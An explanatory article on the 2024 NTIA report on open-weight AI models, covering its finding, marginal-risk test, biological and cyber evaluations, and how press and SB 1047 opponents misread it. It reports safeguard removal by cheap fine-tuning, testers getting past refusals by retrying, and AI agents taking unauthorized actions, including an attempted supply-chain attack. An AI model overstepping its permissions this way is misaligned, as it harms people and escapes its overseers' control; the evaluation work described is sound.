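# Did the US government's 2024 NTIA report find open-weight AI models safe?

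## What was NTIA asked, and what did it conclude?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency within the US Commerce Department that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report on powerful AI models that anyone can download. The agency judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restricting these models at that time or to rule out restricting them later, and it asked the government to monitor the risks and stay ready to act. The report did not find the models safe, though some readers have since cited it as an official finding that they are.

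### What changes when weights are public

An AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running it on a great many examples and adjusting the numbers until the outputs come close to what they want. Anyone with the weights and hardware powerful enough to run them has the model for most practical purposes.

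An AI model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let outsiders use the models only through a website or a programming interface (API). NTIA called open-weight models "open foundation models", and journalists often call them "open source". By 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, had released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones.

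Publishing a model's weights lets users fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on new data. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards, and anyone who removes them can share the altered model. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, for example with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer can still filter what users send and respond to abuse. NTIA noted that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

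The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what users do with it, moderate their use or withdraw their access. Nobody can feasibly undo a release, because people who already have the weights can go on sharing them even if a hosting site deletes its copy. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, which appeals to hospitals and banks because their data never reaches the developer, but the same privacy makes misuse harder to notice.

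Supporters of open release accept most of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July industry letter signed by Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues against prohibiting open weights but acknowledges "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to build more open-weight models but also warns that users can often remove the safeguards easily.

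### The mandate and the consultation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 states that publishing a model's weights can do a lot for innovation but can also create "substantial security risks", for example because users can strip out the safeguards (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult the public and send the President a report within 270 days. The report had to cover the models' potential benefits, risks and implications and recommend policy, but Section 4.6 did not require a ruling on whether they were safe.

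Such a ruling would have been odd because the order made dangerous capability part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model." The term covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as beyond its remit, so a verdict on the larger models would not have covered them, though it acknowledged that many capable open-weight models were that small.

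NTIA (2024) announced its consultation on February 21, 2024. It published the formal request in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and gave the public until March 27 to answer nine questions, most with several parts. NTIA asked how the risks of public weights compared with those of private ones, and what open weights did for competition and research. It also asked whether anyone could estimate how long open models take to match closed ones, and whether a developer could regain control of weights that had already spread. Another question was whether the government should support or restrict the availability of open weights.

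NTIA received 332 written comments, according to its April notice (NTIA, 2024). *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by the law firm Fenwick, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that replied. NTIA also held two public events, and it said it based its findings largely on what it had heard. The report is therefore a review of arguments and published research, and it includes no tests that NTIA ran on any model.

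NTIA published its report on July 30, 2024. On January 20, 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked the order that had called for the report, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

### The finding

NTIA's central finding, stated in the executive summary on page 3, is that current evidence "is not sufficient to definitively determine" either that limits on open-weight models are already "warranted" or that such limits "will never be appropriate in the future". NTIA repeated this in nearly identical words in the conclusion on page 47. On page 40, it left out "definitively" and referred to evidence on marginal risks, meaning the risks that open weights add to those of closed models and existing technology. It found too little of this evidence to conclude either that restrictions "are currently appropriate" or that they never will be.

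NTIA did not conclude that publishing weights will always be acceptable, so its finding can sound like a clearance if only the part about restrictions not being warranted now is quoted. The word "definitively" also matters, because evidence can favor one side without settling a question, and NTIA did not state which side it thought the evidence favored.

NTIA also limits its recommendation on page 36 to the present. It advises the government not to restrict the weights "at this time" but to keep the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights in the future".

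Much of the confusion about the report comes from running together three claims:

- (a) Open-weight models are safe.
- (b) The benefits of open-weight models exceed their risks.
- (c) Present evidence does not justify restricting open-weight models.

NTIA asserted (c). It never said that the models are safe, and several passages are hard to reconcile with that claim. On page 10, NTIA warns that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model. It also wrote that open models had already worsened one harm, the production of sexual abuse imagery.

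NTIA expressly declined to decide whether the benefits of open models exceed their risks. It wrote on page 34 that models are changing too fast, and that extrapolating from current ones is too difficult, to conclude whether open models overall pose more marginal risks than benefits "(or vice versa)". The page therefore doesn't support a claim that either is greater. NTIA also left open whether public weights help cyberattackers more than defenders, and whether they advance safety research more than they create new ways to misuse models.

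NTIA could advise against restricting open-weight models without believing that they do more good than harm, because it was comparing policies and a restriction has drawbacks of its own. One drawback, described on page 40, is that a ban would cut off much of the evidence the government needed, since researchers and regulators learn about open models partly by working with them. An agency can think a ban premature for that reason without having a settled view of the models.

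### The three policy options

Pages 36 to 39 set out three courses of action, each with arguments for and against.

NTIA considered several ways the government could restrict the weights, including bans, export controls, licensing, and staged releases, in which access widens as the developer studies the effects. The argument for restriction was that it might keep malicious users from adapting models for harm. For instance, limits on models trained on biological data could make it harder to design a biological weapon. Restriction might also prevent rival states from building on American work.

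But NTIA expected restrictions to reduce outside scrutiny of advanced models and slow research, including safety research, and thought they might push investment and talent to countries with looser rules. A badly drawn restriction would also miss important harms, because people were making sexual abuse imagery with models far below the 10-billion-parameter threshold. If other countries kept publishing weights, the risks would persist regardless of US policy. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is still unclear whether weights are speech.

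Another option was for the government to monitor open models by evaluating them continuously and building the capacity to respond when one presented an unacceptable risk. This would give it time to hire staff and gather knowledge, and allow narrower interventions later, while the public kept the benefits of open models. NTIA acknowledged several drawbacks. The risks of leaving weights unrestricted would remain, including help to rival states. Monitoring across many agencies would need significant investment, reporting duties would burden small companies in particular, and compelled disclosures could expose trade secrets. If done badly, the effort might use up public money "without substantially mitigating risks".

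The remaining option was to accept openness, by leaving the matter to industry and researchers, or to promote it through subsidies, procurement rules or regulatory support. NTIA saw advantages in this option, which would put the least regulatory burden on developers. It could also widen access for small businesses and for academics, who had fallen behind private companies in AI research, and let more people examine models for flaws.

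But the report then lists "several significant drawbacks" (p. 39). Serious security, societal and strategic risks might still emerge, and a hands-off or promotional policy would limit the government's ability to understand or prepare for them. Incentives for openness "may well exacerbate" many of the risks described elsewhere in the report. If a model could create new biological or cyber threats, everyone from foreign governments to amateurs could use it.

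NTIA chose to monitor open models. If it had found them safe, the obvious choice would have been to accept or promote openness, since most of the drawbacks listed for those options on page 39 involve dangers that the government would fail to foresee or would make worse. Monitoring is expensive, and there is little reason to pay for it if the models are harmless.

### The burden of proof

There are good grounds in the text for concluding that NTIA favored open models as a matter of policy. NTIA put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict them. It said the government should consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit, so a slight excess of risk would not be enough (p. 45; on p. 40, risks must "sufficiently" outweigh benefits). It also said that limits on access would heavily burden the open-weight ecosystem and should require significant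 evidence of risk (p. 45). NTIA went further on page 47, recommending that the government support openness while it monitors, possibly with subsidies for open models. On the day of publication, a press release from NTIA (2024) described the recommendations as "embracing openness".

That preference is different from a finding of safety. A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and it can be assigned without knowing anything about the danger. The rule for medicines is the opposite, since a manufacturer has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. If NTIA had applied that rule to open-weight models, the same limited evidence would have led it to advise holding the weights back. If NTIA had found the models safe, its advice would have been the same under either rule.

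Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, gave much the same account in an interview, Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024). He acknowledged that some people considered the risks very high. He said NTIA had taken its "monitor, but not mandate" approach because the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely.

Like the burden of proof, the support for openness on page 47 doesn't show that NTIA found open-weight models safe. Governments routinely subsidize activities they also regulate for safety, such as nuclear power, and NTIA wanted active monitoring alongside its support.

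Whether NTIA was right to require significant evidence before restrictions is debatable, because that evidence could come too late to be useful. The government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but it cannot recall published weights. NTIA's own report accepted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in an open model. It also warned that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the models.

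## Which risks did the report name, and how did it weigh them?

NTIA found that open-weight models had clearly worsened one harm, the production of sexual abuse imagery. It wrote that no AI model then available, open or closed, helped people with weapons of mass destruction more than the internet did. It found the evidence on cyberattacks, military use by rival states and disinformation too limited or too mixed to reach a firm conclusion. In each case, NTIA was judging how much open weights add to the danger, rather than how serious the danger is overall.

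### The marginal-risk test

On pages 10 and 11, NTIA set three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk from an open-weight dual-use foundation model must be greater than the risk from:

1. closed models of the same kind;
2. other technologies, such as search engines, and AI models outside the order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters;
3. models whose weights are already public.

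Benefits have to meet the same conditions. NTIA wanted to avoid rules that treated open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It added the third condition because a restriction can do little about weights that are already public.

A model can give dangerous information without adding any marginal risk. Suppose a developer is about to publish a model that can explain to an untrained person how to make a lethal poison. If a web search and last year's open models already give the same instructions just as clearly, blocking the new model would protect nobody, so its marginal risk is zero. Now suppose the available instructions leave out a difficult step that only the new model explains. If 2 in 1,000 attempts would succeed without the model and 5 in 1,000 with it, the marginal risk is 3 in 1,000.

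NTIA warned on page 10 that a low marginal risk does not excuse releasing an unsafe model, and that the risks of closed models need managing too. The first warning matters because every release raises the baseline for the third condition. If ten developers each published a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully say that it had added little risk, but the tenth model might be far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

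The test is also hard to apply. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and NTIA acknowledged on page 11 that this research gives relatively little guidance about the marginal risks of future models.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

NTIA wrote on page 15 that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" on these weapons. Uplift here means help beyond what someone could find on the internet. NTIA thought future models might offer it, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or if the models became much better at multi-step reasoning.

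The evidence for this verdict is weaker than the wording suggests. The sentence's only endnote gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. On the same page, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with that from closed models and search engines. It also noted that information may not be the main obstacle, since making a weapon also takes materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill.

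NTIA separately discussed biological design tools, which are AI models that help scientists understand or design biological material such as DNA. Unlike chatbots, which mostly pass on existing information, these tools can produce new information. NTIA therefore wanted policymakers to consider capable design tools even if they fall below the order's size threshold. It quoted a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open-weight design tool. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities is "far from final" once the weights are public.

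Closed models have since become much more knowledgeable about biology. In April 2026, the biosecurity organization SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter turned off. The model outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge, but the results were less conclusive when it had to carry out tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that AI is making it possible for novices to do dangerous laboratory work, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

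These findings make the 2024 verdict hard to repeat for today's closed models, but they do not show how many more people could build a weapon. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. It also found that their effect on real-world risk is substantially uncertain because producing a weapon remains difficult in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

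The most direct test of open-weight models came from OpenAI, which tried to make the larger of its gpt-oss models dangerous before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in the company's safety policy.

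OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology. On most evaluations, another open-weight model already scored about as well, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so the company thought a significant advance unlikely. This reasoning applies the third condition of NTIA's test and has the weakness described above. Wallace and colleagues accepted that gpt-oss might marginally increase the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI also had an interest in the answer because it was deciding whether to release its own product, although its attempt to draw out the model's most harmful capabilities was more demanding than a test of the model as released.

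The results for gpt-oss don't necessarily apply to later models. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks, and it refused none of the potentially dangerous tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

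Newer research on biological design tools supports the Johns Hopkins warning. Some developers remove dangerous data before training so the model never learns from it. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that malicious users may still be able to recover the missing capabilities, partly by fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI found that this filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but that fine-tuning might undo it.

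### Cyberattacks

NTIA wrote on page 16 that the marginal risk of cyberattacks "remains unclear" and probably varies with the type of attack and the skill of the attacker. Attackers could fine-tune an open model on their own data or use one to write malicious software and deceptive emails. NTIA thought deceptive emails and similar tricks might be the largest near-term risk. It also cited a report that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details.

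There were reasons to expect a small effect. Hackers could already download powerful tools such as Metasploit for free, and might not want to spend time and money changing methods that worked. Defenders could also use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

Both closed and open-weight models have improved greatly since then. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

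In the same study, AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to tasks for experts. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

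Open-weight models did worse on long attacks. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model stalled at around step 11. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, likewise found that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but finished none of the long challenges.

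*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it in six or seven. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a route for attackers, so the result is evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected systems. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*.

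These results weaken the argument that open models would add little to the free tools hackers already had. A person using Metasploit still has to plan the attack, but these models can plan and carry out at least part of one without help. The tests don't measure how often criminals use open models, or whether defenders gain more from them than attackers do.

Z.ai took the danger seriously when it announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios reported that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

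The first condition of NTIA's test is a comparison with closed models, which depends on safeguards as well as ability. The Next Web reported that SaferAI could not finish its cyber tests on Claude Opus 4.7, a closed Anthropic model, because the model refused so consistently. A somewhat less capable open model can still be more useful to a criminal if it never refuses.

However, the protection on closed models is far from complete. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. According to Transformer, AISI found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested, though some systems were much harder to break than others. Removing safeguards from an open model can be very cheap by comparison. NTIA cited researchers who removed them from a version of Llama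 2 for less than $200.

### Loss of human control

Executive Order 14110 also listed the risk that an AI model might escape human control, for example by deceiving people. In endnote 7, NTIA called this risk speculative and wrote that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". At the time, AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, could not complete complex or open-ended tasks by themselves. NTIA did note, as a particular concern about open models, that users can remove their safeguards and give them more access to other systems than the developer intended.

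Agents have since become much more capable. By 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could finish unaided was doubling every few months, according to AISI. But its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves to other computers and running there in real conditions, and that there was no evidence yet of a model trying to do so spontaneously, according to Transformer.

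In 2026, however, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software through the components it relies on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

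NTIA's reason for postponing the subject no longer holds, although none of this amounts to a model permanently escaping control. The evidence about open-weight models is more limited. AISI and Irregular measured how well GLM-5.2 could attack a system when told to, which reveals little about what it might do without instructions.

### Military use by rival states

NTIA considered whether "countries of concern" could use American open-weight models for military and intelligence work. These countries could save the cost of training their own models, learn from the design, and run the models where no American company could see them. Open weights might also undercut US export controls on advanced chips, because a country that downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips to train it. NTIA concluded on pages 21 and 22 that the marginal risk to military research "is unknown".

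OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its closed models. NTIA inferred that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. OpenAI, however, concluded from the same case that it could not have stopped the hackers if they had been running the models on their own hardware.

The discussion also relied on the assumption that American open models were ahead of most foreign ones. By the summer of 2026, the most capable open-weight models in AISI's cyber tests came from Chinese companies, so restricting American weights would deny China less than it might have in 2024.

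### Disinformation and political deepfakes

NTIA wrote on page 26 that assessments of the risk from disinformation were "mixed". Open models let more people produce false material, and might help foreign governments tailor it to a particular language and culture. But some researchers argued that the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting people to see the material, and that cheaper production does little to help with this.

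NTIA found that open models had introduced some marginal risk to democratic processes through political deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of public figures (p. 25). It added that open models "may not substantially exacerbate" the problem, because people could already make deepfakes with closed models (p. 26). In January 2024, someone used a closed voice-cloning model to imitate President Biden in phone calls discouraging people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Campaigners in India used open models to make personalized videos for voters, but some accounts after the election suggested that the feared confusion had not occurred.

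### Sexual abuse imagery

NTIA was much more definite about child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It wrote on page 25 that the availability of open models for making this material "represents an increase in marginal risk" over both closed models and existing technologies. People were already using the models for this, and the agency expected the threat to grow as the models improved.

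The report said open models had made it easy and cheap to create realistic fake intimate images, which once took considerable skill and time, even when the target had never shared an intimate picture. Companies with closed models can block such requests more easily, though NTIA acknowledged that someone had used a closed model to make the widely shared fake images of the singer Taylor Swift in early 2024. The volume of material also threatened to overwhelm the police and the staff who moderate online platforms.

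NTIA did not recommend restricting dual-use foundation models in response to this confirmed harm, because the models responsible were too small to qualify. Its main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator with 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the 10-billion-parameter threshold. At the time, no open-weight text-to-image model exceeded 10 billion parameters (p. 23), so a ban on publishing the weights of larger models would have left them all available.

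The finding also does not fit well with NTIA's own test. The test's second condition compares dual-use foundation models with smaller AI models, so harm that people cause with small models is part of the baseline. NTIA acknowledged on page 23 that its discussion of harms to society extrapolated from models below the threshold. It found that open-weight models in general worsened the abuse, but it did not show that the larger models covered by the order worsened it further.

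The government could in principle have restricted small image generators under a different rule, but the order had asked about dual-use foundation models, and people already had copies of Stable Diffusion. NTIA suggested measures aimed at later stages, such as better moderation of illegal and abusive images on online platforms (p. 46). It also doubted that a model's size was a good measure of its danger. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, fell below the threshold but outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA therefore recommended that future definitions also consider a model's capabilities, training data and number of users (p. 44).

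## How did the report come to be cited as a finding of safety?

It is hard to find a documented case of someone saying outright that NTIA found open-weight models safe. The dated overstatements are all from 2024, and they are milder. A few writers said NTIA had found that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. Others reported that the evidence did not justify restrictions but left out that it did not rule them out either. During a dispute over a California AI bill, a senior member of Congress cited NTIA's advice as evidence of how risky the models are. Some of the confusion began with NTIA's own publicity.

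### NTIA's publicity

On July 30, 2024, NTIA published two short summaries of its report with different emphases. It headed the press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". It headed the fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) with the call for monitoring, and limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". In both, NTIA said the government might restrict weights later "if warranted".

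NTIA left both its central finding and its conclusion about sexual abuse imagery out of the two documents. Someone who read only these would learn that NTIA supported openness and wanted monitoring, but not its reasons.

The report's pull quotes, extracts repeated beside the main text, also treat benefits and risks unevenly. On page 2, NTIA used one to list the benefits of open models, but used none for the paragraph on risks that follows. On page 34, the pull quote repeats NTIA's statement that it could not tell whether open models pose more marginal risks than benefits, but leaves out the next words, "(or vice versa)". A reader skimming the page could conclude that nobody had shown the risks to be greater, and miss that nobody had shown the benefits to be greater either. NTIA did use a pull quote on page 11 to warn that evidence of risk might emerge only after a model's release.

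Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, came closest to linking openness with safety. In his interview with Axios, he recalled that people had come to see open-source software as safer because many programmers could inspect it and find bugs. He thought there was "an analog here" for AI.

The comparison with open-source software works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. When programmers find a bug in open-source software, the people running it usually want the repaired version, because the bug puts them at risk. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has no reason to switch to a safer version and can keep using the old weights. Davidson didn't present the comparison as a finding, and in the same interview he acknowledged that the marginal risk was hard to measure. He also called the report "fairly nuanced" and said that NTIA's next task was to help people understand it.

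### Press coverage

The Associated Press story, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024), reported that officials must keep monitoring the dangers and be ready to act. It also quoted Davidson as saying "We continue to have concerns about AI safety". But it quoted only the part of the central finding that said the evidence was insufficient to warrant restrictions. It left out that the evidence was also insufficient to show restrictions would never be appropriate.

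Rediff Money, an Indian business site, then changed the meaning when it reprinted the AP story as *White House Backs Open-Source AI* (2024). O'Brien had written that the White House was arguing in a report that there was "no need right now for restrictions". Rediff Money added a summary saying the White House was arguing in the report that "potential benefits outweigh risks". Nothing in the reprinted AP text supports this, and NTIA's statement on page 34 contradicts it.

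*US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses 'open' AI models* (2024), an article on the technology site DailyAI, twice wrongly attributed to NTIA the view that "the benefits outweigh the risks", the second time on the condition that someone manages the risks. The writer clearly didn't think the models were harmless. He quoted NTIA's warnings that users can remove safeguards and that open weights could undercut US chip controls, and he ended by pointing out that nobody could reverse a release if it created risks regulators hadn't foreseen.

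The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote near the start of its summary that NTIA took "a cautious yet optimistic view" that the benefits of open models "will outweigh the risks". Part of this wording comes from page 4 of the report, where NTIA described "a cautious yet optimistic path" of supporting wide access while preparing for models that might need different treatment. The firm turned a policy description into a prediction about benefits and risks. The summary corrected this much further down, where it quoted both halves of the central finding accurately and explained that NTIA had more tangible concerns about sexual abuse imagery.

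These writers may have assumed that NTIA's advice rested on the usual reason for leaving a product unrestricted, which is that it does more good than harm. NTIA's actual reasoning, about the burden of proof and the need to gather evidence, is less familiar and takes longer to state.

Other outlets made smaller changes. Axios introduced its interview by saying NTIA had decided that open models "should be embraced", which echoes the agency's own press release. In its news story, Axios wrote that the Biden administration was "instructing" the government not to restrict open models, although NTIA could only advise. The story mentioned possible restrictions but presented the report mainly as a commercial decision, with Meta and IBM among the winners and Google and OpenAI as the losers.

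Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that NTIA "found" that the weights of foundation models "should be publicly available". NTIA had advised the government to let developers publish their weights, which is different from saying that they should. The word "found" also makes a recommendation sound like a research result. The article later quotes NTIA's statement that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits was "extremely difficult".

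None of these outlets wrote that NTIA had found open-weight models safe. The clearest error is the claim about benefits and risks, but it is not a claim that the models are safe, since people often accept dangerous technologies because they are useful. Coverage from the weeks around publication also doesn't show how people cited the report in 2025 or 2026.

Accurate summaries were available from the start. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, based on an advance copy, calls the report "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions are needed and quotes both halves of the finding. The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now* notes that restrictions might be useful later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law described the report as "supporting open models", but quoted the sentence on page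 34 in full, including "(or vice versa)". It also pointed out that NTIA had set a relatively high standard for intervention, which fairly describes the agency's policy preference.

### Half of the finding

Several groups that favored open models welcomed the report without saying that it had found them safe. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) describes the evidence of marginal risks as "still uncertain" and restrictions as "not currently warranted". IBM, which had argued for open weights in the consultation, told Nextgov that the report should speed up investment in open-source AI. IBM was more enthusiastic than the report, but it made no claim about safety.

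The advocacy group Public Knowledge wrote that NTIA had found "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions". This is true, but it omits that NTIA also found insufficient evidence to rule restrictions out. Quoting only that second half would be just as accurate and would give readers nearly the opposite impression.

Public Knowledge then went further when its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, said NTIA had recognized that the marginal risks of open models compared with closed ones "are not well-supported by existing evidence". That reasonably summarizes what NTIA wrote about some risks, such as cyberattacks, but it is wrong about sexual abuse imagery, where NTIA found a marginal increase over closed models. Garcia also welcomed NTIA's plan for the government to monitor the models and respond to changes.

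### The dispute over SB 1047

Opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 soon used the report to argue against the bill, which dealt with the safety of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would require developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. Opponents feared that developers would stop publishing weights if they could be held liable for what other people did with them.

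Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, eight days after NTIA published its report. She acknowledged that the risks of releasing potentially dangerous open models might justify the bill's precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). In the next sentence, she reported that NTIA had advised the government not to restrict open models "at this time" and to monitor them instead.

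Lofgren described the recommendation correctly, including its time limit and the monitoring. But her phrase "suggests otherwise" most naturally means that the evidence points to risks too small to justify the precautions, a conclusion NTIA had not reached. If she meant only that nobody had yet made a sufficient case for the precautions, she was close to NTIA's position.

She also applied the advice to a different kind of policy. NTIA had advised against restricting the availability of weights, while Wiener's bill mainly required developers to do safety work. On page 41, NTIA recommended that the federal government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights are published. Wiener could therefore have cited the report in favor of testing, although NTIA was advising the federal government and did not endorse his bill.

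In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) disputed Lofgren's view of the evidence by citing President Biden's order, warnings from biosecurity experts, and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said she had misunderstood the bill's shutdown requirement, which applied only while a model was in the developer's possession and not after its release as open source. He did not mention NTIA's report or challenge her use of it.

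On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes them as saying that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks "are still in their infancy". None of the quoted passages mentions NTIA. The members also complained that the bill largely ignored "demonstrable" risks, including non-consensual deepfakes, so they were not arguing that AI was harmless.

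Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that there was "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, had also signed the letter to Newsom. The two congresswomen called openness "critical to the transparency and safety of these systems", a stronger link between openness and safety than Lofgren had drawn on August 7. They supported this claim with a joint statement published by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and did not cite NTIA.

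Industry groups made stronger claims without relying on the report. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight business and policy groups called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". They quoted academic research to argue that language models posed no existential threat, and did not mention NTIA. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's August 7 letter and its own comments to NTIA.

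Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In the part of his veto message that Roll Call quoted, he objected that the bill ignored whether developers were deploying a system in a high-risk setting. That argument did not come from NTIA's report. Lofgren praised the veto and said any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

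### When a lack of evidence is reassuring

Reading the report as reassurance about the models means treating a lack of sufficient evidence of harm as evidence that there is no harm. This inference is sometimes valid. A patient has good reason to feel relieved if a scan that nearly always reveals a certain tumor shows nothing, but not if the scan often misses that kind of tumor or if no scan was done.

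The difference can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model would substantially help people carry out some kind of attack, and that the test for this never raises a false alarm. If the test would detect the danger 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would detect the danger only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 47%.

NTIA wrote on page 40 that the United States still lacked the means to track many of the dangers from foundation models or to deal with them effectively, so the government could not search for them thoroughly. Outside researchers had studied some models, and their failure to find a particular harm was evidence about those models. But NTIA acknowledged that such studies reveal little about future models.

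That limitation was especially important for SB 1047. California intended to start regulating when companies trained the next generation of models, according to Fenwick, while NTIA wanted the federal government to collect evidence about them. Researchers could not have found harm from models that did not yet exist. Lofgren wrote that no standardized evaluations allowed a developer to confidently confirm that an AI system could cause a "critical harm". This was a serious objection to making developers liable based on such evaluations, but it also weakened her claim about what current evidence suggested.

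Some harms are also much easier to notice than others. Investigators and online platforms could find the sexual abuse imagery that people were making with open models. The groups that signed NetChoice's letter pointed out that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, but that was weak evidence about the danger from future models, because such an attack could be very rare and still worth preventing.

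## What monitoring did the report ask for, and was it done?

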